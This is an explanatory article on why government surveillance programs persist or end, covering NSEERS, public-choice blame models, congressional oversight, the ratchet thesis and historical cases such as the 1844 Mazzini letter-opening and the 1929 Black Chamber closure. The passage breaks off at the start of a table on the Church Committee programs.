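# Whether governments give up surveillance capabilities when public pressure or new technology makes them costly

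## What does it mean for a government to give up a surveillance capability?

Government surveillance is the collection and analysis of information about people by police forces, intelligence services, border agencies and other public bodies. It ranges from tapping one suspect's telephone to fingerprinting nearly every foreign visitor at an airport. Surveillance systems cost money, and some also anger voters, are ruled unlawful or stop working when technology changes. A government can then carry on, accept limits, move the work elsewhere or stop. How often governments stop depends a good deal on how the term is defined.

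A surveillance capability is the practical ability to collect or analyse information about people. A program is one organised use of a capability, with a name, a budget and an agency that runs it. A government can close a program quickly and still have the capability decades later.

### The stages of surveillance

Surveillance has four stages: collection, storage, analysis and use. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a 2021 European Court of Human Rights judgment, describes a similar sequence for bulk interception, which means gathering many people's communications without first selecting individuals as targets. The intelligence services collect the traffic and discard some types that are unlikely to interest them. Computers then search what remains for terms such as a suspect's email address. Analysts read material only after this search. Finally, the services use the material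 to write reports, which they may share with other agencies or foreign partners.

The judges held that the right to private life applies at every stage and that the intrusion grows as the process advances. They considered intercepting messages and immediately discarding some of them a fairly minor interference, but held that merely storing data about someone's private life engages the right. By this reasoning, a government that bars analysts from searching stored messages gives up a good deal, even if it keeps collecting them. Someone who objects to the state holding the messages at all will think it has given up almost nothing, because the next government can lift the ban and search the whole store.

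### The parts of a capability

A surveillance capability consists of equipment, data, staff, suppliers and legal authority. Legal authority is the law, order or court approval under which a program operates. Often a statute authorizes a regulation, which authorizes individual orders.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, relies on American companies for some of its collection. These companies receive government directives under Section 702, the 2008 law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants. A company that objects can go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to review applications for this kind of surveillance. Its 11 judges work in secret, usually with the government as the only party. Yahoo refused to comply with directives under an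 earlier version of the law in 2007, and the court ordered it to comply the next year. Another company, whose name is still secret, challenged a directive in 2022. The court modified the directive, and an appeal court upheld that result in 2023.

Some of these parts last longer than others. Staff leave and equipment ages, but a statute needs no maintenance and old data costs little to keep, so law and data are the most likely to survive a closure. Data can survive because nobody planned its deletion. *DOJ OIG Releases Report on the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* covers three programs at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). In one, the DEA collected bulk records of purchases of a particular good or service without first deciding how long to keep them or how to dispose of them. The Justice Department's inspector general warned that records of buyers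 with no link to crime could stay in government systems for a long time.

### Degrees of giving up

"Giving up" can mean at least six things.

| Degree | What changes | What the government usually still has |
|---|---|---|
| New limits on use | Agencies face tighter rules on searching or sharing the data | Every part of the capability |
| Suspension | The agency stops running the program | The legal authority, the data and much of the equipment |
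| Expiry of the authority | A law lapses on a date set in advance (a sunset clause) because the legislature does not renew it | Equipment, staff and often the data already gathered |
| Closure | The government ends the program and withdraws the rules written for it | Any broader statute underneath, and often the data |
| Deletion of the data | The government destroys what it collected | The means to start collecting again, if the law allows |
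| Loss of the function | No agency can do the work any longer, under any name | Nothing that does the same job |

In practice, governments do not move down this table in order. An agency can delete old data from a program it keeps running, and analysts can keep searching data they collected under a law that has expired.

Deletion is the degree of giving up that outsiders can most easily witness, and Britain deleted its identity card database in front of cameras. The coalition government that took office in 2010 scrapped the national identity card, and the cards stopped being valid on 22 January 2011. On 10 February, according to a government news story, *ID card database destroyed* (2011), the Home Office minister Damian Green helped to shred the last of about 500 hard disks at an industrial site in Essex. The disks and 100 backup tapes, which were then to be incinerated, held the details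 of 15,000 cardholders. This is about as thoroughly as a government can give up a capability, but Britain lost little by it. Officials had built the register for millions of people and it held only 15,000, so no police force or tax office can have depended on it much.

### NSEERS: suspended in 2011, dismantled in 2016

Every legal step in the history of the US National Security Entry-Exit Registration System (NSEERS) is on the public record. The United States set up the system after the attacks of September 2001 for temporary visitors from 25 countries, nearly all of them mainly Muslim (North Korea is usually named as the exception). Males aged 16 and over from those countries had to give fingerprints, a photograph and other personal details on arrival, report again about 30 days later and every year after that, and leave through particular ports.

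The special registration rules began before the September 11 attacks. According to *Removal of Regulations Relating to Special Registration Process for Certain Nonimmigrants* (2016), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published when it withdrew the rules, the immigration service started in 1991 with a narrow regulation for people carrying Iraqi and Kuwaiti travel documents. In 1993 it replaced that regulation with a broader one. The Attorney General could now publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, to require visitors from any country to register. Iraq and Sudan were listed the same day, and Iran and Libya were added in 1996. The service widened the regulation in August 2002 and added Syria in September. Three more notices, between 22 November 2002 and 16 January 2003, added the other 20 countries.

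DHS took 13 years to give up the program. In December 2003 it dropped the automatic 30-day and yearly reporting but kept registration at the border. On 28 April 2011 it took all 25 countries off the list. DHS said in *Removing Designated Countries From the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System (NSEERS)* (2011) that automated systems were already capturing the same information, so entering it again by hand added no security. The notice left the regulation in force and did not order anyone to delete the records. In February 2012 the department's inspector general recommended ending the program. DHS declined because, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Information Sharing on Foreign Nationals* (2012), it wanted to keep the framework "in case it is needed in the future". DHS withdrew the regulation on 23 December 2016, four weeks before Donald Trump took office.

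Withdrawing the regulation made NSEERS harder to revive, but the extra difficulty was mostly procedural. While the regulation stood, NSEERS was what the Congressional Research Service's *Alien Registration Requirements* (2017) called a "turnkey" system, which one more notice would have restarted. After the withdrawal, a new administration would have to write, explain and defend a new regulation. The law firm Berry Appleman & Leiden advised its clients in *Final rule eliminates special registration program for certain travelers* (2016) that this would make a revival harder. But the underlying statute did not change, and a federal appeals court had already ruled that it permitted distinctions by nationality and that NSEERS was constitutional. In 2002 the immigration service had gone from proposal to final regulation in 60 days.

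Nobody has tested how easily NSEERS could have been restarted while it was suspended. DHS reported in 2016 that it had found no need even to consider reviving the program in the five years when a single notice would have been enough, so the claim that suspended programs restart easily rests here on the legal design. The claim that dismantled programs are harder to bring back has had a partial test, and the result counts against it. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to make unregistered non-citizens comply with a general registration duty that dates from 1940 and that the government had rarely enforced. DHS published an interim rule on 12 March, and it took effect on 11 April, 81 days after the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Alien Registration Requirements* (2026) notes DHS's estimate that 2.2 to 3.2 million people might need the new form. Advocacy groups sued, arguing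 that DHS should have invited comments first. A judge refused to block the rule, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. By then DHS had made the rule final in *Alien Registration Form and Evidence of Registration* (2026), which lists among the benefits fuller information on where non-citizens are.

Unlike NSEERS, the 2025 rule singles out no nationality, and it rests on a neighbouring section of the statute. But it shows how quickly a government can act when an old law is still on the books. The 2016 repeal prevented the government from restarting NSEERS with a single notice, but this added only weeks or months of delay and a new rule that opponents could challenge in court.

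The government also kept the ability to track foreign visitors, and by 2016 it knew far more about them than before. In 2002 border officers neither photographed nor fingerprinted most temporary visitors. By 2016 they did both to nearly all of them, whatever their nationality, under a system that began in January 2004. Airlines and shipping companies were also sending passenger lists in advance, and other databases tracked foreign students and visa-free travellers. The change was still real for the men on the old list, who no longer had to report to the government because of their passports.

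### Four kinds of cost

Governments face four kinds of pressure to give up a surveillance capability. The simplest is expense, including staff time. Political pressure comes from lost votes, hostile press or trouble with allies. Legal pressure comes from adverse rulings, lawsuits and the work of following the rules. Technical pressure arises when a system stops producing usable information because it is badly built or because circumstances have changed, as when people switch to encrypted messaging.

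NSEERS incurred three of the four costs. Registration took about 30 minutes per person on each arrival, according to the American Immigration Council's *DHS Removes Countries from Special Registration List*, and the inspector general found that it took up a significant part of border officers' working time. The database often did not work properly, and officers thought the reports were of little use. Campaigners spent years calling for an end to the scheme, which a contributor to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, described as "at once discriminatory, counterproductive and expensive". Legal challenges caused the government little trouble, because courts either rejected them on the merits or held that they had no jurisdiction.

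It is harder to say why NSEERS ended. The official explanation, that the scheme was redundant, accounts well enough for the government's decision to stop using it in 2011. It doesn't explain why the government removed the regulation in December 2016, when it had been idle for more than five years and the inspector general's advice was nearly five years old. The timing was probably political. A president who had promised "extreme vetting" of travellers from certain regions had just been elected, and opponents of NSEERS were urging the outgoing administration to dismantle the framework before he could use it.

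DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, gave three reasons why governments end programs (saving money, inefficiency and political ideology) and judged ideology the most important. An earlier RAND paper, *Public policy termination*, distinguishes ending a government function from ending an organisation, and examines why termination is so rare. The distinction also applies to NSEERS, which has ended as a program even though the function of registering foreign visitors is larger than ever.

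### What outsiders can see

NSEERS is easy to study because, unlike most surveillance, it worked through published rules. Stellarwind, the program that the Bush administration created after September 2001, began in secret. Congress wrote parts of it into law in 2008, but the public learned how the government was using that law only in 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden disclosed documents about it. Court files are a poor substitute for leaks. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the DEA, in two of its bulk-data programs, told staff to keep the information out of affidavits and court pleadings and to obtain it again by another route, such as a fresh subpoena for the particular case. This practice, known as parallel construction, would have left a defence lawyer reading the file with no sign that the program existed.

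Secrecy distorts the count of closures in two directions. When a government closes a known program and secretly replaces it, outsiders count a closure that did not really happen. When an agency quietly drops a program that outsiders never knew about, they miss a real closure. Suppose the public knows of ten programs and has seen four of them close, a rate of 40 percent. If two of the four have hidden successors, the true rate among the ten is 20 percent. Now suppose there were ten more programs that nobody disclosed, and agencies ended six of them without replacing them. The true rate across all twenty is 8 in 20, which is 40 percent again. Outsiders cannot tell from published cases alone whether the errors cancel in this way.

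The known cases are also unrepresentative, because they often became known through a leak or an inquiry. They have drawn more public anger than the average program, so they are weaker evidence of what agencies do with a system that is expensive but gets no public attention.

Watchdogs with access to classified material can fill part of the gap. In the United States the main one for counter-terrorism is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent body with five seats. President Trump forced out its three Democratic members in 2025. That left only Beth Williams, and the board needs three members to conduct official oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Its staff have kept publishing reports, including one listed in PCLOB's *Events and Press* that found the FBI's process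 for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did little to steer resources. But when the staff endorsed Section 702 in April 2026, civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the view of one member, so even the board's sound findings now carry less weight with those groups.

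## Why do surveillance programs outlast the reasons given for them?

The NSEERS regulation stayed in force for more than five years after DHS judged the scheme redundant. Surveillance programs often survive after the case for them has weakened. The usual explanation comes from public choice theory, a branch of economics that assumes officials, legislators and voters respond to personal gains and losses much as buyers and sellers do. According to this theory, a program lasts as long as the people who could end it would lose more by ending it than by leaving it alone.

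### The fear of blame

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2013), in *It's Smart Politics to Exaggerate Terrorist Threats*, imagined two politicians. One preaches fear and demands harsh security measures, and the other tells voters that terrorism is a small risk they can live with. The calm politician isn't rewarded in either case, because the fearful one takes the credit if ten years pass without an attack, and an attack ends the calm one's career.

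Anyone who proposes to relax an existing surveillance measure risks being blamed for a later attack. In *The NSA Surveillance Controversy*, Austen Givens (2013) described the worst case, in which an attack comes within a week of a repeal. Voters would connect the two even if the repeal had nothing to do with the attack, and the politician who led the repeal would become the person who "turned off the alarm system".

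This reasoning fits into a small model. An official keeps a program when

p × B > c

Here p is the chance that an attack happens during the official's time in office and that people blame the official for having closed the program. B is the work, income and reputation the official would lose because of that blame. The last term, c, is the program's burden on the official. It includes the hours spent defending the program and any votes lost over it, but almost none of the money, because taxpayers pay that.

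Suppose an official is deciding whether to close a surveillance program. There is a 2 percent chance of a serious attack over the next four years and, if one happens, a 50 percent chance that opponents and the press trace it to the closure. The official then has a 1 percent chance of being blamed. If the official values a ruined career at $3 million, closing the program has an expected cost to the official of $30,000. Suppose also that the program costs taxpayers $100 million over the four years, the amount Government Executive's *The Costs of Spying* (2020) gives for the NSA's collection of American call records between 2015 and 2019. The official's own share is less than a dollar. If defending the program takes time worth $5,000 to the official, the official will keep it as long as the chance of blame is above about 1 in 600.

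Suppose the program prevents no attacks. The public is paying $100 million for nothing, but the official's calculation still favours keeping the program by six to one. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, the program would have to cut the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent to be worth its price to the public. A program that works raises p somewhat, because closing it makes an attack more likely, but an official can easily have reason to keep a useless one.

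People may also blame an official who kept the program and failed to stop an attack, so p should be the difference between the two risks of blame. If an official who kept the program would be blamed after one attack in ten, p falls from 1 percent to 0.8 percent and the expected cost of closing the program falls from $30,000 to $24,000, which doesn't change the decision.

*A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) largely supports the model's assumption that people pay little attention to the odds when they assign blame. After an attack, people assigned blame according to how severe and upsetting it was, with little regard for how likely it had been. Drawing attention to the likelihood changed how people wanted to spend an anti-terrorism budget beforehand, but had no effect on blame once they believed an attack had happened. Correctly explaining in advance that a risk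 is tiny therefore does little to protect an official from blame if an attack happens.

These findings concern the public's judgments, and the evidence that officials act on those judgments is more anecdotal. Schneier noted that the Transportation Security Administration, which runs American airport checks, had twice tried to let passengers carry small blades again, and politicians stopped it both times. He also argued that staff who maintain terrorist watch lists have many reasons to add a name and none to remove one.

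Fear of blame better explains why public programs last than why secret ones do. Few people can blame an official for closing a program they have never heard of, although an inquiry after an attack may uncover the decision. Secret programs would therefore be easier to close if secrecy didn't also protect them, mainly by hiding what they cost.

### Budgets, contractors and hidden prices

The economist William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) gave the standard account of why agencies grow. He assumed that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget, since salary, staff, prestige and influence tend to rise with it. In his model, the legislature knows roughly what the agency's service is worth but not what it costs to provide, so the agency can make an all-or-nothing offer.

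Suppose an agency runs listening stations that cost $6 million a year each. The first is worth $10 million a year to the legislature, and each additional station is worth $1 million less than the one before. A legislature that knew the costs would stop at five stations, because the sixth would be worth only $5 million. The agency instead offers nine stations for $54 million. Nine stations are worth $54 million to the legislature, so it is no worse off than with none and has no reason to refuse. The last four each cost more than they are worth, but the legislature can't tell because only the agency knows what a station costs.

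Niskanen's argument implies that agencies will do too much surveillance, but not that any particular program will survive. An agency head has good reason to drop a weak program if the money can go to something better, but good reason to hide the weakness if the agency would lose the money. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against much government surveillance, makes a blunter version of the argument, that agencies always seek larger budgets, payrolls and powers. The NSA's decision to end its own call-records collection in 2019 is hard to reconcile with that claim.

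Contractors add to the pressure to keep programs running. Schneier noted that every new security technology, from cameras to body scanners, has a company lobbying for its purchase. Officials also leave government to work for its suppliers. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, found that 70 percent of the 108 three- and four-star generals and admirals who retired between 2009 and 2011 took jobs with defence contractors or consultants. An official who expects such a job has a reason not to cancel a supplier's contract. But the 70 percent figure covers senior officers of all kinds, and nobody seems to have counted how many surveillance programs survived for this reason.

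The political scientist Amy Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* gives reason to think that contractors matter less in intelligence than in ordinary defence. Makers of spy satellites mostly can't lobby in public or remind legislators of the jobs in their districts, as makers of fighter aircraft can, because the satellite programs are secret. One congressional staff member told Zegart that there was much less lobbying in intelligence and that all of it took place behind closed doors. But a supplier lobbying in private may need to persuade only a few people, with no opponent there to respond.

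Secrecy also hides the cost of surveillance programs from the taxpayers who fund them. After the Snowden disclosures of 2013, President Obama welcomed a public debate about the NSA's programs, but the government did not tell the public what they cost. The Cato Institute's *Three Questions about NSA Surveillance* said that publishing the figures would hardly help terrorists but might amaze taxpayers. Americans learned what the later call-records program cost in 2020, after the NSA had stopped running it.

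### Why legislators gain little from oversight

Congress could make up for voters' ignorance, since its intelligence committees can see secret budgets. Zegart interviewed more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and nearly all of them thought oversight was bad and getting worse. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Between 1985 and 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 161 for the Senate Banking Committee. These counts exclude phone calls, informal briefings and the plans that officials drop because they expect a hostile hearing.

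Zegart explains this by electoral incentives, an argument she also developed with Julie Quinn in *Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2010). Few voters follow intelligence, the interest groups are weak, and no region depends on it as Iowa depends on farming. Members can't tell their constituents much about their work. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, told her that "No member ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by joining the committee.

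Intelligence oversight is also hard to learn. Only two of the 535 members of the 2009–2010 Congress had ever worked for an intelligence agency. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, estimated that learning the basics took half of a member's eight-year term. The Senate abolished its term limit in 2005, but the House kept its own. Zegart thinks the House limit survives because it lets members move quickly to committees that win more votes. Her counts are old, but when the political scientist Henry Farrell interviewed her before the 2022 elections, he still took it as given that House members did not seem to value the work.

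Even a committee that understands a program may be unable to end it, because a different committee controls the money. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV revealed that the Senate Intelligence Committee had voted twice, with support from both parties, to end a secret satellite program. The Appropriations Committees overruled it. According to press reports that Zegart cites, the cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and the satellites could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. Senator Kit Bond said that the appropriators usually got through the whole intelligence bill in about twenty minutes. Oversight still had some effect. A staff member told Zegart in 2009 that the Senate had objected to three satellite programs in five years and that two had ended, although both were funded for longer than they should have been.

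### Why an agency's advice needs discounting

Legislators who lack expertise rely on the agencies to tell them which powers matter. Dragu (2011), in *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?*, gives a reason to distrust that advice even when it is sincere. In his model, an anti-terrorism agency and a terrorist organisation each choose how much effort to make, and their efforts together determine the chance of a successful attack. The law sets how much privacy people have, and Dragu examines how changing it affects both sides' efforts and the chance of an attack.

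In his model, weaker privacy protections do not necessarily make people safer, because both sides adjust their efforts, and the agency always prefers weaker protections, even where they make an attack more likely.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the seemingly paradoxical second result can hold. In this example, the agency counts each percentage point of attack risk as 5 units of loss and each team of investigators it has to run as 1 unit. The table compares its options.

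| Privacy rules | Teams | Attack risk | Agency's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 2.0% | 20 |
| Strict | 4 | 3.5% | 21.5 |
| Weak, with bulk data | 10 | 1.8% | 19 |
| Weak, with bulk data | 4 | 2.4% | 16 |

Under strict rules, the agency runs ten teams of investigators. Once it has bulk data, it can do passably with four, so it cuts back and accepts a higher risk. The agency is better off, but the public is in more danger. People who cared about the money saved might still agree with the agency's choice, but they would be wrong to think the data had made them safer.

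Dragu later extended the argument with Mattias Polborn in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (2015), which concludes that legal limits can help an executive prevent terrorism, and that officials who want more discretion should have to show that it brings the security they promise. Both papers are theoretical and don't measure whether a real agency has made people less safe in this way. In Dragu's model, the agency asks for weaker protections whether or not they help, so its insistence on keeping a power is not evidence that the power protects anyone.

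### The ratchet and its critics

Blame, budgets and weak oversight might explain why a single program survives. The ratchet thesis is that, over several crises, surveillance powers grow in each one and do not fall back to their earlier level. The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the idea its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which is about the size of American government in general. He claimed that government may shrink after a crisis but stays larger than it would have been if its earlier growth had simply continued. For example, an agency with 1,000 staff might be growing by 2 percent a year when a crisis pushes it to 1,500. If it has fallen back to 1,300 five years after the starting point, it is still larger than the roughly 1,100 it would have reached without the crisis. Part of Higgs's explanation is that people get used to the new powers.

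The United States after 2001 is the standard example for surveillance. *Police State, U.S.A.*, by Christopher Coyne and a co-author, lists police powers that the government took after the September 11 attacks and still held two decades later. The government also used older powers more often. Givens notes that the FBI issued about 8,000 national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval, in 2000, and 56,000 in 2004.

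The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are the best-known critics of the ratchet thesis. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they argue that it doesn't explain what would let powers grow in an emergency and then keep them from shrinking, and that it assumes people who agree to emergency powers fail to foresee that the powers will last. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power, and that believers in the ratchet overlook opposite trends, such as the growth of individual rights.

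The blame model partly explains why surveillance powers persist. A recent attack raises both the perceived chance of another and the penalty for looking careless, so officials add powers. Removing a power later requires someone to take a personal risk. Coyne adds that governments fail to return to the old balance when a threat recedes because officials can't know how much security each citizen would trade for liberty, and because secrecy stops even voters who want to check what the government is doing. But the blame model doesn't show that every crisis must leave governments with more powers than the last one did. In the 1970s, Congress and the executive both placed new limits on the intelligence agencies, which couldn't have happened if powers only ever grew.

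Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, used three laws to test the claim that emergencies expand executive power: the American authorisation of military force in September 2001, the Patriot Act of October 2001, and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, which followed the London bombings of July 2005. In each case the executive got much less than it asked for. The Bush administration wanted to detain foreigners indefinitely without judicial review, but Congress allowed seven days and added a right of review. Tony Blair's government wanted to hold terrorism suspects for up to ninety days and lost the vote.

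Vermeule presents evidence against the idea that frightened legislators grant governments unlimited powers. His evidence is less informative about whether those powers are later reduced, and one of his footnotes supports the ratchet view that they tend not to be. House Republicans had insisted that many of the Patriot Act's more controversial powers expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them several times, made some changes to protect civil liberties, and then made most of them permanent.

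John Quiggin (2010) suggested in *The policy ratchet and the erosion of civil liberties* that a policy ratchet holds only if most of the political elite agree on a distant goal, so that each step looks like progress towards it. The welfare state had the goal of ending poverty. For security powers, he thought the goal would have to be something like freeing police and presidents from legal obstacles. Readers of his blog answered that a ratchet needs no shared goal, only officials who feel pressure to add restrictions and none to remove them, and that it may even work better if nobody thinks about where it leads. Quiggin replied that people who want only a little more security should then be wary of each step, since they would have no remedy if they got too much, but he conceded that this assumes a good deal of rationality.

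The readers' account fits the blame model better. Quiggin's stronger evidence against a universal ratchet is Australia, where in 2010 the government was moving to soften its 2005 anti-terrorism laws and repeal old sedition offences, while American politicians were making no similar retreat. If blame worked the same way everywhere, the two countries should not have differed so much.

Technology may increase surveillance even without a crisis. Brian Pascal's *What Last Week's NSA Leaks Can Teach Us about Technology and Politics* contrasts modern collection with a police officer following a suspect on foot. Officers are scarce, so police have to choose whom to follow. But phone companies already hold their customers' records, and Sprint received eight million police requests for location data in about a year from September 2008. As surveillance gets cheaper, officials have less reason to limit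 it, including in hybrid regimes, where elections take place but the rulers tilt them. Pascal's account supports Posner and Vermeule on why surveillance grows. It also strengthens the blame model, because a program that costs almost nothing is easy to keep.

### Do voters simply want these powers?

Surveillance powers may also last because threats last and voters want protection, a more generous reading than the explanations above, which all treat survival as a failure of politics. The first explanation Givens lists is that anti-terrorism laws may stick because they work, and that a law written against one group may be useful against another. In a later exchange, Posner and Vermeule described public support for new security measures after 2001 as a simple recalculation, since the attacks had shown that better security might save thousands of lives rather than the hundreds people had earlier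 assumed.

Experimental evidence supports this view. *Security Versus Liberty in the Context of Counterterrorism* reports a study that varied the size of a terrorist threat, the intrusiveness of the government's response and whether the threat was foreign or domestic. People accepted larger cuts in civil liberties when the threat was larger, which is a sensible response. But surveys show that the public does not always favour more security. The political scientist Darren Davis asked Americans to choose between security and civil liberties on a series of specific questions. In his first wave of interviews after the 2001 attacks, 61 percent chose liberties on most questions, and by 2004 the figure was 65 percent.

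If surveillance programs survive because voters want them, those that achieve little should end once voters know this, but voters usually don't know. The NSA's call-records program cost $100 million and produced unique information only twice in four years, according to Government Executive, and the public had no way to learn this while the program was running. Voters who support a program without knowing its value give the government only a weak mandate for that program, though they may give it a real mandate to do something.

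The two explanations also overlap. Officials fear blame from voters, so an official who keeps a program out of fear is, in a sense, obeying the voters. The two camps disagree about whether voters punish officials in proportion to the danger. The experiments by McGraw and colleagues suggest that they don't, because blame depended on how terrible an attack was and very little on how improbable it had been. That gives officials a reason to keep programs aimed at terrible but very unlikely events, even if the same voters would drop them after calmly considering the odds.

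### When the theory predicts that a program ends

The inequality p × B > c also implies that an official will give a program up only if the expected blame falls or the personal cost of keeping the program rises. Four conditions can bring this about.

If an official closing a program can say that another system does the same job, the chance that people trace an attack to the closure might drop from one in two to one in twenty. In the worked example, expected blame then falls from $30,000 to $3,000, less than the $5,000 cost of keeping the program. DHS gave the existence of a substitute as its reason for suspending NSEERS. Programs close most easily this way, but the public gains least because the capability continues in the substitute.

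A program may be more likely to end when its burdens fall on the people who can end it. NSEERS took up the time of border officers who worked for the department that ran it. Airport passengers bear most of the burden of a ban on liquids, so the officials who could lift it have little to gain. A court order, a staff revolt or a lost election can shift the burden to the decision-maker, as can a budget rule that makes an agency pay for a program out of money it wants for something else.

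A surveillance program may be known to yield little. If an independent review finds that it achieves nothing, an official who ends it can cite that finding to critics after an attack, while an official who keeps it has to defend the waste. It is unclear how much the finding would protect an official from blame. McGraw and colleagues found that stressing an attack's low likelihood did not reduce blame afterwards, but people may respond differently to evidence that a program was useless.

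Finally, some programs stop unless legislators renew them. Repealing a program requires someone to lead the effort, and that person is easy to blame. When a law has an expiry date, legislators can end it by failing to agree, which Givens argues takes almost no political capital. This advantage shrinks if the agency's supporters force a recorded vote on renewal, because members who vote no are then easy to identify. Section 702 has an expiry date, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly, including in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

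## Has public outrage ever ended a surveillance program for good?

Public anger makes a surveillance program personally damaging to the officials who keep it, which can persuade them to close it. Outrage has helped to stop programs in Britain and the United States, in one case for about seventy years. But it has seldom kept a later government from resuming the same work, and some of the best-known programs ended before the public heard of them.

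### Mazzini's letters, 1844

Giuseppe Mazzini, a revolutionary who wanted to unite Italy as a republic, had lived in exile in London since 1837. Austria, which ruled much of northern Italy, asked Britain to watch him. On 1 March 1844 the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, signed a warrant for the Post Office to open Mazzini's mail. Clerks copied the letters, resealed them and sent them on. Mazzini became suspicious and had poppy seeds and grains of sand put into envelopes addressed to him, and the envelopes arrived empty.

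Thomas Duncombe, a radical MP, presented a petition on Mazzini's behalf on 14 June. Marjorie Stone recounts in *Joseph Mazzini, English Writers, and the Post Office Espionage Scandal* that ten days later he told the Commons the Post Office had opened 60 to 70 letters from 25 to 30 people under a single warrant, although the law required one for each letter. Staff had also altered the time stamps to hide the delay. In July Duncombe accused ministers of passing what they learned to Austria. Later that month, after a failed uprising, the authorities in Naples executed Emilio Bandiera, who had written to Mazzini, and his brother. Historians still disagree about how much the British letter-opening contributed, because the Austrians also had informants.

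Graham would neither confirm nor deny anything. Ministers conceded an inquiry in each House, but the Commons committee met in secret, and the government filled it with members unlikely to sympathise with Mazzini. Its task was to study the law and history of letter-opening, which kept it away from Mazzini's complaint. The historian F. B. Smith, whom Stone quotes, called the two inquiries' reports "mindless, evasive compilations". The reports did confirm that Britain had long opened the mail of foreign embassies and its own citizens.

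The government then gave up much more than the committees had asked. It closed the Post Office's Secret Office, which opened diplomats' mail, and the Deciphering Branch, which had broken foreign codes since the early eighteenth century. Britain had no regular codebreaking office in London again until the First World War. Warrants for opening private letters also stopped for about three decades. The historian David Vincent writes in *Surveillance, privacy and history* that this was the only time since at least the sixteenth century that Britain had no postal surveillance.

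Graham's critics wanted visible rules, and no MP in the debates called for an end to all surveillance. They preferred a law requiring the Post Office to tell people when it had opened their mail. Parliament never passed one, so the Home Secretary kept the power to issue warrants. Because ministers had stopped using that power quietly, they could resume without public notice, and by the early 1880s, when Irish republicans were bombing British cities, the Home Office was using it again.

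Vincent calls the affair the first modern panic about privacy and finds six elements in it:

- Someone exposed an abuse, in this case by means of the missing poppy seeds.
- The government tried to conceal what it had done.
- A revolution in communications was under way. Britain had introduced cheap, prepaid postage in 1840, and railways and the telegraph were spreading at the same time.
- People feared the new networks, which carried family secrets through the hands of officials.
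- The public could see where power lay and therefore whom to blame, whether Graham or the Austrian government.
- The press had the means and the appetite to exploit the story. The magazine *Punch* drew Graham as Paul Pry, a busybody from a popular farce, and sold "Anti-Graham" envelopes.

According to Vincent, the six did not come together again in the nineteenth century. Writing after the Snowden disclosures of 2013, he thought the intervals between panics were getting shorter.

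The practice probably ended mainly because it was clear who was to blame. An official who closes a program usually fears blame for a later attack, but here the blame had already fallen on Graham, the minister who signed the warrant, and his reputation never recovered. His successors could see this, and after the working-class Chartist movement faded in 1848, they had less to fear from leaving letters unopened.

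The number of letters sent did not fall in the short term, and it grew from 200 million items a year to 3.5 billion by 1914. Vincent suggests that governments may draw the awkward lesson that people complain about surveillance but accept the risk. The figures are weaker evidence of indifference than they look, since nobody in 1844 had another cheap way to send news to a relative in a distant town. But they do show that the Post Office lost no business over the scandal, so the pressure on ministers that led to the halt was political.

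### The Black Chamber, 1929

The most famous closure in American intelligence, that of the Cipher Bureau, happened without public outrage. The bureau, later known as the Black Chamber, was a small codebreaking office that the State and War Departments set up in 1919 under Herbert Yardley. Telegraph companies secretly gave it copies of foreign governments' coded messages, which Yardley's staff decoded. During the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the bureau read Japan's instructions to its delegates. American negotiators therefore knew that Tokyo would eventually accept a ratio of ten American battleships to six Japanese, and they could hold out for it.

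Henry Stimson became Secretary of State in 1929, learned of the bureau and withdrew his department's funding. The bureau could not continue without it and closed on 31 October. Stimson thought the work dishonourable and later explained, "Gentlemen do not read each other's mail." The public knew nothing of the bureau until 1931, when Yardley, by then short of money, described its work in a bestselling book, *The American Black Chamber*. Congress responded in 1933 by making it a crime for officials to publish material from decoded diplomatic messages.

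The Army replaced the bureau within months. It was already planning to move codebreaking into its Signal Corps when Stimson made his decision, and it gave the job to William Friedman, its leading cryptologist. Friedman took over Yardley's files, and by the spring of 1930 he was hiring mathematicians for a new Signal Intelligence Service. The Navy had run its own codebreaking unit since 1924 and kept it going throughout.

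Recovering the skill took longer than setting up the office. Friedman's recruits spent their first years in training and did not solve the main cipher machine used by Japanese diplomats until about 1936. The United States therefore lost perhaps six years of regular access to Japanese diplomatic messages. As Secretary of War from 1940, Stimson himself read decoded Japanese messages supplied by the successor to the organisation he had closed.

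His decision is a good test of what one determined official can do. He controlled the money, faced no opposition from voters and acted on principle, but the capability survived because another department wanted it.

### The Church Committee, 1975–76

In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. A new Congress, elected after President Nixon resigned over Watergate, met in January, and the Senate quickly set up a committee under Frank Church of Idaho to investigate the intelligence agencies. Its reports covered three programs that are still cited as examples of surveillance abuse.

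| Program | What it did | Scale | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
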